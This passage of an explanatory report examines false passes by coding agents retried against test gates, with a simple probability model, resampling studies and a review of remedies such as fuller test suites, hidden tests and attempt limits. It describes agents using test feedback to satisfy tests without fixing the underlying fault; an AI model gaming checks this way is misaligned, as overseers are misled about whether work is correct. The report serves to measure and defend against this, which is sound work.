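| 5 | 41 | 20 | 27 | 22 |
| 20 | 88 | 44 | 71 | 59 |

In the first case, allowing up to 20 attempts raises the pass rate from 10% to 88%, but half of the accepted results are wrong. In the second, five in six are wrong. More attempts produce more passes, but the share of accepted results that are correct stays at *s*/(*s* + *f*).

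The problem is worse when tasks vary in difficulty, as real ones do. Suppose 50 of the 100 tasks are easy, with *s* = 50% and *f* = 5%, and the other 50 are hard, with *s* = 1% and *f* = 5%. On the first attempt, about 16% of the passes are false. By the fifth, the agent has already passed the tests on nearly all the easy tasks, and about 59% of the new passes are false. A patch that passes on the first attempt is therefore better evidence of success than one that passes on the fifth.

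Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write short Python functions up to 200 times per task, accepted the first version that passed a basic set of tests, and checked it against a much larger set. The share of accepted functions that failed the larger set rose with the number of attempts. Weaker models also produced more of these false passes, so some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

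They then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty *c* for each false pass. In the simple model above, another attempt is worth making only if *s* is greater than *cf*. With *s* and *f* both at 5%, *c* must therefore be less than 1. In the experiment, when the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models. When the penalty was high enough, it was zero.

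The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent that must pass a completion gate usually sees the failed test before it tries again. That feedback may help it find the real fault, which raises *s*, or help it satisfy the test without fixing the fault, which raises *f*. The revision experiment suggests that both happen.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Running more tests is the best-supported remedy for false passes. Simply running the project's complete test suite caught 68 of PatchDiff's 877 patches. Newly written tests catch more, but they can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and had to correct their new tests in 53 of them because the tests were too closely tied to the developers' patch. Strengthened tests therefore need to be checked against correct alternative solutions, as UI-Mate's team did with its verifiers.

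The evidence also supports using language models to find tests that are too strict, though it is weaker for letting a model repair them. One of Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would have accepted a path to a program in the wrong folder. Whoever maintains the check can use the tests a model flags to decide which ones to read.

The results from Stroebl and colleagues directly support limiting the number of attempts, but only for short functions. It also makes sense to hide some tests from the agent until it has finished, because the revision experiment shows that the visible tests become less informative as the agent works to pass them. The hidden tests remain a fair check only if the agent doesn't get their results and try again.

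Tests written by a model aren't yet a good substitute. *SWEPatchTest* (Wu et al., 2026) tried such tests on many correct and incorrect patches for each issue. The best setup wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix in 59% of tasks. The tests also accepted every correct patch in the sample and rejected every incorrect one in only 9% of tasks. This standard is demanding, and the official tests determined which patches counted as correct, so mistakes in those tests carry over to the results.

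*SWE-Proof* offers early evidence for a more ambitious approach, in which the agent works from a formal specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the code must do. When agents wrote the specification themselves, the search for hidden differences lowered their average pass rate by 0.1 points, compared with 27 points when they used structured English. This comparison doesn't show whether the specification matches what the user wanted, and the contracts in Evidence-Carrying Termination have the same weakness.

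Other remedies are only proposals so far. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new benchmark tasks from scratch, so that the description and the tests match from the start. Aggarwal and Hu suggest adding the missing requirement to the description and leaving the test alone, but they haven't measured how much this would help. METR suggests that agents could fix many of the problems if they received a maintainer's comments, which they didn't get in its study.
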